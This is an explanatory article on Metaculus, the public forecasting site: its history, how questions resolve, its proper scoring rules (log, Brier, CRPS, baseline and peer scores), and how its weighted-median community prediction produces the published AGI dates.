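# Metaculus as a Public Source of AI Forecasts

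## What Metaculus is and how it began

Metaculus is a website where people estimate how likely future events are, or when they will happen. Anyone can sign up and forecast for free. The site combines the answers to each question into one public number and scores every forecaster once the outcome is known. Subjects include elections, epidemics and rocket launches. One of the most-cited questions is when artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arrive. AGI roughly means an AI system that matches people across most kinds of mental work.

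Anthony Aguirre and Greg Laughlin, two physicists at the University of California, Santa Cruz, created Metaculus with Max Wainwright, a data scientist and former postdoctoral researcher. Aguirre is a cosmologist who had recently co-founded the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of AI and other powerful technologies. Laughlin is an astrophysicist who has worked on prediction over timescales ranging from milliseconds, in high-frequency trading, to billions of years, in the stability of the solar system.

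Sources differ on when Metaculus was founded. The date is November 2015 on the EA Forum, 2014 in Aguirre's biography at Silicon Flatirons, and 2016 in writing by Metaculus staff. Late 2015 is most likely, because *Scientific prediction markets* (2015), a notice on an astronomers' forum, was already directing readers to the site on 30 December 2015.

The founders' aims for Metaculus are better documented. In *Predicting the Future (of Life)*, Aguirre (2016) complained about experts who call a catastrophe "not very likely" and refuse to say whether they mean one chance in ten or one in a million. Without a number, nobody can weigh a runaway greenhouse effect against an engineered virus or a hostile superintelligence, or decide how much to spend on each. In Ronson's early profile, *The Crowd Sees Tomorrow Coming*, Aguirre blamed the same lack of credible predictions for public complacency about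 AI.

He proposed breaking large questions into small ones. A nuclear war might begin with protests by ethnic Russians in Estonia, then a NATO build-up there, then deaths among the demonstrators, then fighting between armies. Each step is easier to judge than the whole sequence. If, for illustration, a forecaster gives the steps probabilities of 20%, 30%, 10% and 5%, each assuming the earlier ones have happened, the chance of the full sequence is 0.2 × 0.3 × 0.1 × 0.05, or 0.03%. Enough such chains would form what Aguirre called a "probability map" of possible futures.

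Drawing the map would take a large crowd, a way to identify its good forecasters, and software to combine their answers. Aguirre was encouraged on the second point by the Good Judgment Project, a US government-funded forecasting study, which had found that forecasting is a lasting skill that people can learn. According to Metaculus' *FAQ*, the site's name comes from the Mentaculus, a probability map of the universe in the Coen brothers' film *A Serious Man*.

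In an early test, Metaculus users put the chance that Britain would vote to leave the European Union in the June 2016 referendum at 32%, and Britain voted to leave. Aguirre replied in Science News' *Website tests predictive powers of the hive mind* that the site exists to find probabilities, not to give yes-or-no answers. One such result does prove very little, since things with a 32% chance happen about a third of the time. Stronger evidence against a forecaster would be a long record in which the stated probabilities and the outcomes fail to match. The magazine reported a first check of that kind, on some 2,000 predictions, and found that events users had called 80% likely had happened about eight times in ten. That was encouraging, though the site had only 1,300 registered participants and less than a year of results.

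Metaculus started partly to serve the Future of Life Institute, but when Filan (2025) asked Aguirre in an interview how useful it had been there, he answered, "Surprisingly little." He said that once people have agreed exactly what a question means, hardly any decision depends on whether the answer is 70% or 80%, and that the value lay mostly in making the question precise. He gave two exceptions. One was the war in Ukraine, which Metaculus had rated much more likely than most people expected, and he believed a few people left the country because of it. The other was AGI, where he thought a forecast of 2030 rather than 2035 makes a real difference to what AI safety researchers work on.

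### The life of a question

One of the site's first questions was whether a "biohacker" would create a new life form that enters the ecosystem by July 1, 2016. Reasonable people could disagree about whether that had happened, because this wording alone doesn't establish who counts as a biohacker or how different an organism must be to count as new. Metaculus questions therefore come with resolution criteria, the written conditions that determine how and when a question is settled.

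Under the current rules, any logged-in user can propose a question, though the staff write many of them. Moderators choose among the proposals and edit the wording. An accepted question first appears as "upcoming", and its text can still change in response to comments. Once the question opens for forecasting, Metaculus strongly discourages changes to the text, because a new definition would change the meaning of forecasts already made.

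To forecast on a yes-or-no question, a user moves a slider to a probability. The site hides the crowd's forecast for a while after the question opens, so that the first few answers don't influence later ones. Users can revise their forecasts as often as they like until the close date. By default, a forecast lapses after a tenth of the question's lifetime unless the user confirms it, which keeps forgotten forecasts out of the crowd's forecast.

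After that, the question stays unresolved until Metaculus administrators enter an answer. They entered No for the biohacker question. Its page lists 98 forecasters and a community prediction (the site's combined forecast) of 11%.

Some Metaculus questions are closed without an answer. One was whether at least 100 Russian troops would enter Kyiv before the end of 2022. They probably did, but nobody could produce clear evidence, so the administrators resolved the question as Ambiguous. Another was when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition", a word that researchers define in different ways. In that case the facts were clear enough but the question was flawed. Since 2023, Metaculus has had a separate label, Annulled, for flawed questions. Neither Ambiguous nor Annulled questions count towards anyone's score.

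The staff compare resolution criteria to a legal contract and follow the text wherever they can. This is fair to the forecasters, who all read the same text, but a question can resolve Yes on a technicality or stay open after most people think the event has happened. A reader who sees only the headline number won't know which conditions it depends on.

### Dates, medians and quartiles

A binary question has a yes-or-no answer. A numeric question asks for a quantity, such as the average number of new US jobless claims in July 2021 (the answer was 395,000). A date question asks when something will happen. Metaculus also offers multiple-choice questions and "conditional pairs", which ask how likely one event is if another happens and if it doesn't.

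On numeric and date questions, forecasters draw a curve over the whole range of possible answers instead of giving a single best guess. One slider sets the position of the peak and others set the shape, and forecasters can blend up to five curves. On a date question, the area under the curve between two dates is the probability that the event happens between them, and the area to the left of a date is the probability that it happens by then.

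The following invented figures show how one forecaster's curve might add up for the question of when people will first land on Mars.

| Date | Chance that a landing has happened by then |
|---|---|
| 2035 | 10% |
| 2040 | 25% (lower quartile) |
| 2048 | 50% (median) |
| 2065 | 75% (upper quartile) |
| 2100, the end of the range | 90% |

The median is 2048, so the forecaster sees a 50% chance of a landing before then and a 50% chance of a later landing or none. The quartiles are 2040 and 2065, which means a 25% chance of a landing before 2040 and a 25% chance of no landing by 2065. The last 10% of the probability lies beyond the end of the range and includes both a landing after 2100 and no landing at all.

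The forecaster gives even odds that people will first reach Mars after 2048. The most likely single year is around 2040, where the curve peaks before a long tail to the right. Forecasts of new technology often have this shape, because there is a limit to how soon a technology can arrive and hardly any limit to how late. A newspaper would probably summarize this forecast poorly, as a prediction that people will reach Mars in 2048.

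Quartiles mean something different on a binary question than on a date question. The 11% forecast on the biohacker question has a range of 5% to 20%, which contains the middle half of the forecasters' answers and so shows how much they disagreed. On a date question, the range shows how uncertain the combined forecast is about the date, so the quartiles could be decades apart even if every forecaster drew the same very wide curve.

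### Markets, surveys and panels

Metaculus asks people for the probability of an event and combines their answers. People often call it a prediction market, but its forecasters stake nothing. On an actual prediction market, such as Kalshi or Polymarket, traders buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens. If a contract pays one dollar and costs 30 cents, someone who believes the chance is 40% expects to gain 10 cents by buying it. Such purchases push the price up, and observers read the price as a probability. In *Less Noise, More Truth*, Metaculus says its forecasters are instead motivated by leaderboards, medals, tournaments with cash prizes, and the wish to be right and to contribute to a public resource, much as Wikipedia's editors do.

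People have long argued about whether money would make the forecasts better. A trader who bets carelessly loses money, and one who knows something has a reason to bet more, so a market gives weight to confidence and information, unlike a count of volunteers. Markets have more trouble with distant events, because a bet on the 2040s locks up the stake for decades and few people will accept that for a modest gain. They also need topics that attract traders. Slate Star Codex's *Why Not More Excitement About Prediction Aggregation?* (2017) recommended the site partly because US law then kept cash markets small and they mostly covered elections. The law has since loosened, but markets still have trouble with distant dates, and for a long time questions about AGI involved such dates.

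An expert survey differs from Metaculus in who answers. Researchers pick a group, such as political scientists or people who publish machine-learning papers, and usually question it once. The result shows, within limits, what that group believes. Metaculus forecasters choose themselves, so their combined forecast doesn't represent the opinion of any profession. But they can update whenever news arrives, and they build up a public record of how accurate their forecasts were, which survey respondents seldom do. The two methods can also be used together. In early 2025, according to Metaculus (2025), the academic group Bright Line Watch asked 500 scholars a set of questions about American democracy to compare their answers with the Metaculus crowd's.

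Readers can also hire a closed panel of superforecasters, people with a record of top accuracy in tournaments run by the Good Judgment Project or its successor company. In *The AI Forecasting Agenda*, Alexander (2026) says such a team costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. Metaculus is free to read, but Alexander complains that it covers only a small sample of general-interest questions, and that the resolution criteria on both Metaculus and prediction markets often surprise readers.

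Metaculus also has a closed panel of paid Pro Forecasters, who must have at least 75 resolved questions, a year of experience, and a history of explaining their reasoning clearly. They work mostly on projects for outside partners. "A Metaculus forecast" can therefore come from a dozen hand-picked people or from a thousand volunteers. The well-known AGI dates come from the volunteers.

### From science project to public benefit corporation

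The early site reflected its founders' interests. Futurism's *Forecasting the Future* reported that users were estimating whether SpaceX would launch to Mars in the 2018 launch window and whether self-driving taxis would be available by the end of that year. Other questions were about gene-edited babies and whether Elon Musk would dig more kilometres of tunnel than Donald Trump would build of border wall.

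COVID-19 gave the site a more urgent subject. In *Prediction Tools Can Save Lives in the COVID-19 Crisis*, Laughlin (2020) argued for crowd forecasts of the epidemic. Gaia Dempsey, an augmented-reality entrepreneur whom the founders had courted since 2019, ran the site's pandemic project and then became chief executive. In *Metaculus*, a blog post written sometime before 2022, Laughlin counted about half a million predictions from more than 10,000 users.

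The count passed one million in September 2022. When Metaculus (2022) announced this, it also said that it had become a public benefit corporation, a type of American company that may make a profit but writes a public purpose into its charter. It committed to developing the forecasting community, informing people who serve the public good, widening access to forecasts, and reporting on its progress each year. It also named AI as one of its four main focus areas, along with biosecurity, nuclear security and climate change, and began hiring a team for it. According to Dempsey, the staff doubled that year. Metaculus started the Pro Forecaster programme in the same period, in response to the war in Ukraine.

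Deger Turan became chief executive in 2024. He came from the AI Objectives Institute, where he had developed software to help governments hear from under-resourced communities, according to FAS's *Vehbi Deger Turan*. Within months, Turan (2024) announced that Metaculus would publish its source code. He said the company had held back partly because it feared some forecasters would study the code for ways to game the scores, but a new scoring system had by then run for some time without trouble. One commenter, a developer of forecasting tools, doubted that many outsiders would manage to reuse such a large program. The staff rewrote the site from scratch before the release, and by early 2025 Metaculus reported that a dozen organisations had made their own copies of the code. The commenter's doubt may still be fair, because copying the code is much easier than running a forecasting site on it.

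More than 17,000 people from over 100 countries registered for a contest that Metaculus ran with the investment firm Bridgewater Associates in early 2025. But the contest offered $25,000 in prizes and a route to a job, and registering takes only a minute. An ordinary question draws far fewer people. Many of the newer participants are AI programs. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) compared 274 AI forecasting programs with ten Pro Forecasters. Metaculus leaves such programs out of the community prediction by default, so its published AGI dates still come from human accounts.

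## How forecasters are scored

Metaculus forecasters stake no money, so the scores have to give them a reason to answer carefully and truthfully. A badly chosen formula would reward dishonest forecasts. Suppose a forecaster's score were the probability they gave to whatever happened, so that 80% earned 0.8 if the event occurred and 0.2 if it didn't. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* applies this formula to a fair die. Someone who gives an honest 17% chance of a six would earn 0.72 on average, while someone who says 5% would earn 0.80. A forecast of 0% would earn the most, even though a six is clearly possible.

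### Why the log score rewards honesty

A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get their best expected score by stating what they believe. It is strictly proper if every other answer gives them a worse expected score. In 1950, Glenn Brier became the first to look for a score that forecasters could not game by being dishonest, according to *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025).

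All of Metaculus' scores come from the log score, the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. A forecaster who was certain of the right answer scores 0, and any other forecast gets a negative score. A forecaster who said 80% gets −0.22 if the event happens and −1.61 if it doesn't.

To see why this rule is proper, take a forecaster who believes the chance of an event is q and tells the site p. The expected score is

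q ln p + (1 − q) ln(1 − p)

The slope of this expression, as p changes, is q/p − (1 − q)/(1 − p), which simplifies to (q − p) / (p(1 − p)). The slope is positive when p is below q and negative when p is above q, so the expected score is highest at p = q. With the die, an honest forecast of 17% averages −0.45, which is better than −0.54 for 5% or −0.50 for 30%.

### The Brier score and CRPS

Studies of the site's accuracy often use other proper scores, such as the Brier score. It is (p − y)², where p is the forecast probability and y is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better. A forecast of 80% scores 0.04 if the event happens and 0.64 if it doesn't. A forecast of 50% always scores 0.25.

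The Brier and log scores differ most for probabilities near 0% or 100%. If something happens that one forecaster put at 1% and another at 0.1%, their Brier scores are nearly the same, at 0.980 and 0.998, but their log scores are −4.6 and −6.9. Metaculus wants good forecasts of consequential events with probabilities below 10% or above 90%, so it prefers the log score. However, under the log score, one overconfident answer can wipe out the gains from many good ones.

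For numbers and dates, the Brier score's counterpart is the continuous ranked probability score, or CRPS:

CRPS = ∫ (F(x) − 1{y ≤ x})² dx

Here F(x) is the forecaster's probability that the answer is x or lower, y is the true answer, and 1{y ≤ x} equals 1 if the true answer is x or lower and 0 otherwise. On a date question, this amounts to adding up the Brier scores for "will it have happened by x?" over every possible date x.

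*Exploring Metaculus's AI Track Record*, an analysis of resolved AI questions, uses Brier scores for yes-or-no questions and CRPS for the rest, on roughly comparable scales. CRPS adds up the squared error in a forecaster's probabilities, so lower is better. If people first land on Mars in 2045, a forecaster who was certain of 2040 was completely wrong for five years about whether the landing would have happened yet, and scores 5. Another, who put half the probability on 2040 and half on 2050, was off by a half for ten years, and scores 0.25 for each year, or 2.5 in total.

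Metaculus scores date questions only on the height of the forecaster's curve at the true answer. If that answer is 2045, a forecast with a sharp peak at 2040 earns no extra credit for being closer than one with a sharp peak at 2090. In a survey, many users said they found this counterintuitive, but overall preferences were fairly evenly split and Metaculus kept its method. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that different proper scores can rank the same imperfect forecasters differently, however much data there is. A Metaculus leaderboard and an outside study using CRPS could therefore put different forecasters ahead without either containing an error.

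### Baseline, peer and spot scores

The baseline score compares a forecast with ignorance. On a yes-or-no question, ignorance means 50%, and the formula is

baseline score = 100 × (ln P − ln 0.5) / ln 2

where P is the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. Saying 50% always earns 0 and a perfect answer would earn 100. The site only accepts probabilities between 0.1% and 99.9%, so actual scores run from −897 to +99.9.

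On a continuous question, meaning one about a number or a date, ignorance is a flat curve, and Metaculus uses

baseline score = 100 × (ln f − ln b) / 2

where f is the height of the forecaster's curve at the true answer, on a scale where a flat curve across the whole range has a height of 1. The value of b depends on whether the answer can fall outside the range. It is 1 if it can't, 0.95 if it can do so at one end, and 0.9 if it can do so at both, because the ignorant forecast reserves 5% for each open end. Dividing by 2 gives continuous questions about the same average score as binary ones. Metaculus also adds a thin layer of probability, 0.01 high, under every curve, so nobody can score minus infinity. If the answer does fall outside the range, the site scores the forecast like a yes-or-no question about whether it would.

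Forecasters can also raise their expected score under this formula by doing research. An honest forecaster who can't do better than 50% expects a score of 0, one with good grounds for 80% expects +28, and one with good grounds for 95% expects +71. Gneiting and Raftery (2005) say in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation* that proper scoring rules encourage careful assessments as well as honest ones.

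The peer score compares a forecast with everyone else's on the same question:

peer score = 100 × (ln P − the average of ln P for all other forecasters)

The peer scores on any question add up to zero. This corrects for difficulty, because forecasters can't all get high peer scores on an easy question, even though nearly all of them get high baseline scores. On continuous questions, the score uses curve heights instead of probabilities. Metaculus gives the same formula for binary and continuous questions, but its published limits for continuous ones (±408, compared with ±691 for binary) match the formula only if the result is halved, as it is in the baseline score.

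A spot score uses the same formulas but counts only the forecast in place at one moment, normally when the community prediction first becomes visible. It suits comparisons where constant updating would give some forecasters an unfair advantage. Metaculus uses spot peer scores to compare AI programs with its Pro Forecasters, according to *AI forecasting in 2026* (2026).

Suppose three people forecast a binary question at 80%, 60% and 50%, and never change their forecasts. If the event happens, the baseline score for the 80% forecast is 100 × (−0.223 + 0.693) / 0.693, or +67.8. The other two forecasters have log scores of −0.511 and −0.693, which average −0.602. The first forecaster's log score of −0.223 is 0.379 higher, and multiplying that by 100 gives a peer score of +37.9. The rest of the table is calculated the same way.

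| Forecast | Baseline if Yes | Baseline if No | Peer if Yes | Peer if No |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | +67.8 | −132.2 | +37.9 | −80.5 |
| 60% | +26.3 | −32.2 | −5.3 | +23.5 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | −32.6 | +57.0 |

If the question resolves Yes, the forecaster who said 60% was on the right side of it but still gets a slightly negative peer score, because another forecaster said 80%. The 80% forecast scores badly if the question resolves No, so in this example its expected peer score is positive only if the real chance of Yes is above 68%.

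### Averaging over time

Because people revise their forecasts, Metaculus averages each score over the life of the question. Forecasters can therefore raise their scores by starting early and updating promptly. Suppose a binary question is open for five days and resolves Yes. A forecaster who skips the first day, says 40% on the second, 70% on the third and fourth, and 80% on the fifth has daily baseline scores of 0, −32, +49, +49 and +68, for a final score of +27.

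If a question resolves early, every remaining day until its scheduled close counts as a zero. The zeros keep the average proper, although new users often find them unfair because they reduce the reward for being right. Metaculus gives the example of an employee who has a 20% chance of losing their job after a review this week and, failing that, a 5% chance of losing it at the end of the year. The honest forecast is 24% this week and 5% afterwards. If the average stopped at resolution, the expected score would be +36 for the honest forecast and +68 for forecasting 99% this week. With the zeros included, the honest forecast has the higher expected score, at +56 compared with +48.

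Good Judgment Open, another public forecasting site, stopped averaging a forecaster's scores when a question resolved. In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) calculated how much this could distort forecasts. If a question had a 10% chance of resolving Yes in two weeks and would otherwise resolve No after a year, a forecaster would do best by starting at 74% rather than 10%. They also showed that averaging over the full scheduled period, as Metaculus does, removes the problem.

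### From points to two rankings

Until November 2023, the main score was Metaculus points, which mixed a comparison with chance and a comparison with other people:

points = a × L + b × B

The score was aL + bB, where L was the log score relative to 50% and B, which lay between −2 and 2, was the result of an imaginary bet against every other forecaster. The weights a and b grew with the number of forecasters N, so the same answer could earn far more on a popular question. The weight a was 45 + 15 log₂(1 + N/30), and b was 30 log₂(1 + N/30). With 30 forecasters, a was 60 and b was 30, while with 210 forecasters both were 90.

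Points were a proper score on any single question. But the site added them up, and forecasters generally lost points only when they were both confident and wrong, so the way to climb the rankings was to answer everything. A high rank could therefore reflect accuracy or just the number of questions answered. Lawsen and Sempere, one of whom was among the top 50 forecasters, thought a newcomer could reach the top 100 within months by just copying the community's median. They also found that at least one of the top ten had done worse per question than the community prediction.

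Metaculus now ranks forecasters separately by Baseline Accuracy and Peer Accuracy. Baseline Accuracy is the sum of a forecaster's baseline scores, so it still rewards forecasting on more questions. Metaculus says it likes having a score that people can reliably increase with time and effort. Peer Accuracy is an average of peer scores, meant for people who would rather work hard on a few questions.

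When Metaculus staff tried ranking people by a plain average of their scores, the winners were people who had answered fewer than five questions and been lucky. When they required at least 30 questions, the winners had answered barely more than 30. They then decided to add zero scores to any record with fewer than 40 questions to bring it up to 40. Since 2024, according to Metaculus' *Medals FAQ*, the site has divided each person's total peer score by their total coverage, treating any coverage below 30 as 30. Coverage is the share of a question's life during which the person had an active forecast, and total coverage is the sum across questions. Someone with full coverage of ten questions and an average peer score of +30 would therefore rank at +10.

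The peer score also replaced a "relative score" that compared forecasters with the community prediction. Most forecasters had negative relative scores, and many found this demoralizing. Peer scores average zero, and the community prediction's own score is usually positive because it beats most individuals, so forecasters can still usually earn a positive score by copying it.

A proper scoring rule gives forecasters their best expected score when they report their true beliefs, but people who want to win a contest may have a different aim. Sempere and Lawsen simulated a five-question tournament with a perfect forecaster and about 30 ordinary ones. The perfect forecaster finished in the top three 13.5% of the time when it answered honestly, and could raise that to 17.3% by misstating the spread of two of its five forecasts. The advantage of distorting a single answer shrank a lot after about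 ten questions. Since March 2024, Metaculus has divided tournament prizes in proportion to the square of each person's total peer score, which avoids a sharp cut-off between winners and losers.

### What scoring can do for AGI questions

The two best-known AGI questions are a hard case for these scoring methods because nobody receives a score until a question resolves. Metaculus' *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (2020) asks when one system will pass four fairly modest tests. It opened on 18 January 2020 and closes on 1 January 2200. Metaculus' *When will the first general AI system be devised* (2020) sets four harder tests, including a robotics task, and runs from 23 August 2020 to 24 December 2199. Either question can resolve early if a system passes its tests.

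In early December 2026, the community's estimate for the harder question was 15 April 2030. If the question resolves on that day, it will have been open for 9.6 of its scheduled 179 years, and the average will count the remaining 95% of that time as zero. A forecaster who had put the sharpest curve the site allows on the right date from the first day would get a baseline score of about +10, below the +13 average for continuous questions. A forecaster who started in December 2026 would lose less than one point by giving the right date half the density they thought it deserved.

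The rankings will take even longer to settle. A question that closes early stays in the time period to which Metaculus originally assigned it, so that optimists don't get credit before pessimists could be proved right. Read literally, this rule puts the AGI questions in a ranking that can't end before the last day of 2199. The spot score on the easier question counts only forecasts standing on 20 January 2020, two days after the question opened, so later forecasts can't affect it.

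The scores on these questions are still proper. Multiplying a proper score by a small number doesn't change which forecast is best, and reporting a true belief takes no longer than reporting something else, so a tiny incentive is enough to keep forecasters honest if they care at all about the eventual score. But reading the technical literature, revising a curve every few months and thinking about the years after 2050 all take hours, and a point or two gives forecasters very little reason to put in that time.

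Forecasters lose the incentive to be honest if they care only about points they will receive soon. Sempere and Lawsen quote a forecaster in the top 1% of another platform, CSET-Foretell, on a question about an American antitrust lawsuit. A Yes would bring a lot of points soon, but a No would probably take five years, and the forecaster wrote that by then "I wouldn't care".

Forecasters who don't care about points awarded far in the future would have an incentive to report earlier dates on an AGI question. Suppose a forecaster sees a 60% chance of AGI by 2060 and doesn't care about points awarded after that. Their best strategy is to put all of their probability before 2060, so the median they report is the date by which they actually see a 30% chance. Hardly anyone is likely to bother for so few points, but this is not very reassuring, since it only means that the incentive is weak.

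The remaining incentives are reputation and interest. Metaculus tells would-be forecasters that the site aims to be "interesting and fun" and lets them build a track record. An AGI forecast adds nothing to that record until the question resolves, so until then a forecaster's standing on the subject depends on their record elsewhere and on how well they argue in the comments. Readers can judge whether those arguments are sensible before they can check whether the predicted date is right.

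Interest in the answer may motivate forecasters more than scoring does. People deciding what to study or where to work have reason to want the right answer even without a score. It is hard to say how many of the question's 1,900 forecasters fit that description and how many entered a date once and never returned.

One advantage of weak scoring is that AGI forecasters have few points to lose by sharing a good argument, so they have much less reason to keep it to themselves. On an ordinary question, explaining one's reasoning can raise rivals' scores and lower one's own, because peer scores add up to zero. One top-ten forecaster told Sempere and Lawsen about commenting less for this reason, especially in tournaments with cash prizes.

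A defender of the AGI forecasts could reply that people who have learned on hundreds of resolved questions to avoid overconfidence and to update on news will keep those habits on AGI questions. A plausible mechanism is that forecasters treat scores as feedback and learn to do what earns good scores. Sempere and Lawsen described that process as a danger of flawed scores, but forecasters should learn good habits from sound scores equally well.

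The reply is partly right, since general skills such as reading resolution criteria closely and keeping some probability for surprises probably carry over. But the scores also reward people for spending their time on questions that resolve soon, and the CSET-Foretell forecaster reached the top 1% by doing so. The reply also applies only to people with a track record, whereas the community prediction gives a newcomer's recent forecast as much weight as a veteran's.

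Metaculus is about eleven years old, so nobody has had feedback there on a forecast for twenty or thirty years ahead. The case that forecasting habits carry over from scored questions to AGI questions is therefore stronger for the near part of a forecaster's curve than for the far part. In 2026, experienced users have been scored many times on medium-term questions like the chance of AGI by 2030, but never on one with a horizon as long as 2070.

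## How individual forecasts become one published number

The community prediction takes no account of anybody's scores. A person's influence on it depends only on how recently they forecast compared with everyone else. For a yes-or-no question, Metaculus calculates it in four steps:

1. Keep only each person's latest forecast, and leave out any that they have withdrawn or allowed to lapse.
2. Number the forecasts from oldest to newest, so that the oldest is 1.
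3. Give forecast number i a weight proportional to e^√i.
4. Line the forecasts up from lowest to highest and take the weighted median, the forecast at which the running total of weight reaches half.

These five invented forecasts show the arithmetic.

| Forecast (oldest first) | Weight, e^√i | Share of total weight |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.7 | 9.3% |
| 30% | 4.1 | 14.1% |
| 40% | 5.7 | 19.3% |
| 60% | 7.4 | 25.3% |
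| 70% | 9.4 | 32.0% |

The running total is 42.7% at the third forecast and passes half at the fourth, so the community prediction is 60%. An ordinary median would be 40%. If the person who said 20% now switches to 70%, their forecast becomes the newest and the community prediction rises to 70%.

### The √n rule

According to Metaculus, about √n people have to forecast or update before the community prediction changes substantially on a question with n forecasters. This follows from the weights, e^√i, which sum to about (2√n − 1.5)e^√n for n forecasts. Removing the newest √n forecasts lowers the square root of the count by about 0.5, which multiplies the total by roughly e^−0.5, or 0.61. The newest √n forecasts therefore hold about 40% of the weight, whether the question has a few hundred forecasters or many thousands.

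For the 1,900 forecasters on Metaculus' AGI question, √n is about 44. If all their forecasts are still active, the newest 44 carry 40.5% of the weight, the newest 59 carry half and the newest 100 carry 70%. The oldest 1,000 together carry less than 0.001%, about 1/2,500 of the weight of the newest forecast alone.

Statisticians measure this kind of concentration with the effective sample size, which is the square of the total weight divided by the sum of the squared weights. Here it comes to about 170. An average with these weights is about as noisy as a simple average of 170 people's forecasts, so the figure of 1,900 greatly overstates the effective size of the crowd.

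The weights depend on the order of the forecasts, not their age in days, as a Metaculus employee notes in *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best*. On a quiet question, a two-year-old forecast can still be the newest. On a question with 1,900 forecasters, a forecast falls to half the weight of the newest one after about 60 more have come in, which could take days after a big announcement and months at other times.

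The default expiry rule does little to clear out old AGI forecasts, because those questions are scheduled to run for so long that a forgotten forecast could remain active for 18 years. If the question stayed popular, that forecast's weight would be tiny by then. Someone who updates every week always has one of the newest forecasts, so the formula favours people who follow a question closely, as well as anyone who has just arrived.

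### Combining curves on date questions

On a date question, Metaculus averages the forecasters' curves, using the same weights, and takes the median date from the combined curve. This is different from taking the median of everyone's median dates.

Suppose forecasters with 60% of the weight see a 70% chance of AGI by the end of 2030, and the others see a 10% chance. The combined curve gives 0.6 × 70% + 0.4 × 10%, or 46%, so the published median date is a little after 2030. If Metaculus asked the same people a yes-or-no question about AGI by the end of 2030, the weighted median would be 70%. The forecasts on two Metaculus pages can therefore seem inconsistent even if each forecaster's own answers agree.

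Averaging the curves keeps the minority's view in the result, but it can also produce a curve that matches no one's forecast. For example, forecasters with 52% of the weight might be sure AGI will arrive between 2028 and 2032, while the rest are sure it will arrive between 2050 and 2070. If each group spreads its probability evenly, the combined median is near the end of 2031. If the first group's share falls to 48%, the median jumps to late 2050, even though no one has changed their forecast. Real forecasts overlap far more than this, so real jumps are smaller, but the median date still moves most easily where the combined curve is low.

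### Extreme forecasts and new arrivals

Extreme forecasts have little effect on a median because only which side of it they fall on matters, not how far away they are. In the five-person example, raising the newest forecast from 70% to 99% leaves the community prediction at 60%, while a weighted mean would rise from 51% to 61%.

Date questions have the same protection. If the newest of 1,900 forecasters is certain that AGI will arrive tomorrow, that forecast adds at most 1.2 percentage points to the combined curve at any date. The published median moves to the date by which the other forecasts combined give a 49.4% chance, a shift that would hardly show on a graph.

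Newcomers can have a large effect as a group because they all enter at the top of the order. If 44 newcomers are all certain that AGI is imminent, the published median moves to the date by which existing forecasters see only a 16% chance of AGI. About 60 such newcomers could set the date by themselves. A real wave, such as the one that reached the AGI questions in 2022, has a weaker effect because most newcomers draw wide curves.

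Whether this sensitivity is a fault depends on why the forecasters came. If a new AI system has just made the old forecasts obsolete, a number that a few dozen people can move is more useful than one that stays the same until a thousand absent users return. But a few dozen readers who come from a popular article and agree with it will move the number just as far. The formula cannot distinguish the two cases because it uses neither the forecasters' records nor their reasons.

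### Medians, means and odds

Other reasonable ways to combine probabilities include the ordinary mean and the geometric mean of odds. The second method converts each probability p into odds, p/(1 − p), takes the geometric mean of the odds, and converts the result back into a probability. For three equally weighted forecasts of 40%, 50% and 90%, the median is 50%, the mean is 60% and the geometric mean of odds gives 65%. If the last forecaster goes up to 99%, the median stays at 50%, the mean rises to 63% and the odds method gives 80%.

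Averaging odds treats the step from 90% to 99% as large because it cuts the chance of being wrong by a factor of ten. This helps if the confident forecaster has good evidence and hurts if they are careless. A median discards the extra confidence in both cases. *Wisdom of the crowd vs the best of the best of the best* suggests that the geometric mean of odds is probably the better simple choice for yes-or-no questions.

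The documentation for MetaculR, a package for the statistical language R, shows how much the choice of method matters by combining the forecasts on one real Metaculus question in six ways.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Median, newer forecasts weighted more | 71.0% |
| Mean, newer forecasts weighted more | 72.4% |
| Median, equal weights | 76.5% |
| Mean, equal weights | 76.6% |
| Mean of log-odds (same as the geometric mean of odds) | 73.4% |
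| Mean of log-odds, pushed away from a baseline | 85.3% |

Switching between a median and a mean changes the combined forecast by at most about one percentage point, while giving newer forecasts more weight changes it by four or five. The last row is an outlier because its method deliberately makes the combined forecast more confident, a step called extremizing in MetaculR. One question isn't enough to determine which method is most accurate, but it does show that a published figure such as 71% depends partly on how the forecasts were combined.

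The median forecast of a quantity can hide the outcomes that matter most. A participant in the online discussion *Metaculus and medians* complained about this, arguing that for an epidemic the upper tail may account for most of the expected harm. In the same discussion, the weakly general AI question came up as a case where an average would be silly. If a forecaster puts 90% on 2030 and 10% on 2190, the average date is 2046, a year they give no chance. The median, 2030, is a better summary, but a reader who sees only that year won't learn about the remaining 10%.

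### The Metaculus Prediction

From June 2017, Metaculus calculated a second number, the Metaculus Prediction. It gave more weight to people with good track records, and then pushed the combined forecast towards 0% or 100%.

The weights came from an internal reputation score. New users began at −0.5, and each time a question resolved, Metaculus updated their reputation based on how many points they had earned compared with other forecasters. The score was an imperfect measure of skill because, under the old points system, people who forecast late in a question's life usually earned few points, so they could lose reputation even when they were right.

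The case for extremizing is that each forecaster has only part of the evidence. Suppose two people both start at 50%, find independent pieces of evidence, and each end up at 70%. Someone who had both pieces would multiply the odds, 2.33 × 2.33, and reach 84%. Averaging the two forecasts gives 70%, which is too low.

Metaculus kept its exact method private. A standard formula, given in *Recalibrating probabilistic forecasts to improve their accuracy*, can be written as

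new odds = δ × (old odds)^γ

With δ = 1 and γ = 1.5, a forecast of 70% becomes 78%, 95% becomes 98.8%, and 50% stays the same. If events that the crowd puts at 70% happen 80% of the time, extremizing improves the average Brier score from 0.170 to 0.160. If they happen only 60% of the time, it worsens the score from 0.250 to 0.272. Extremizing therefore helps when the crowd is underconfident and hurts when it is overconfident. The argument from independent evidence is also weaker on Metaculus than in a sealed survey, because forecasters can see the community prediction and read each other's comments.

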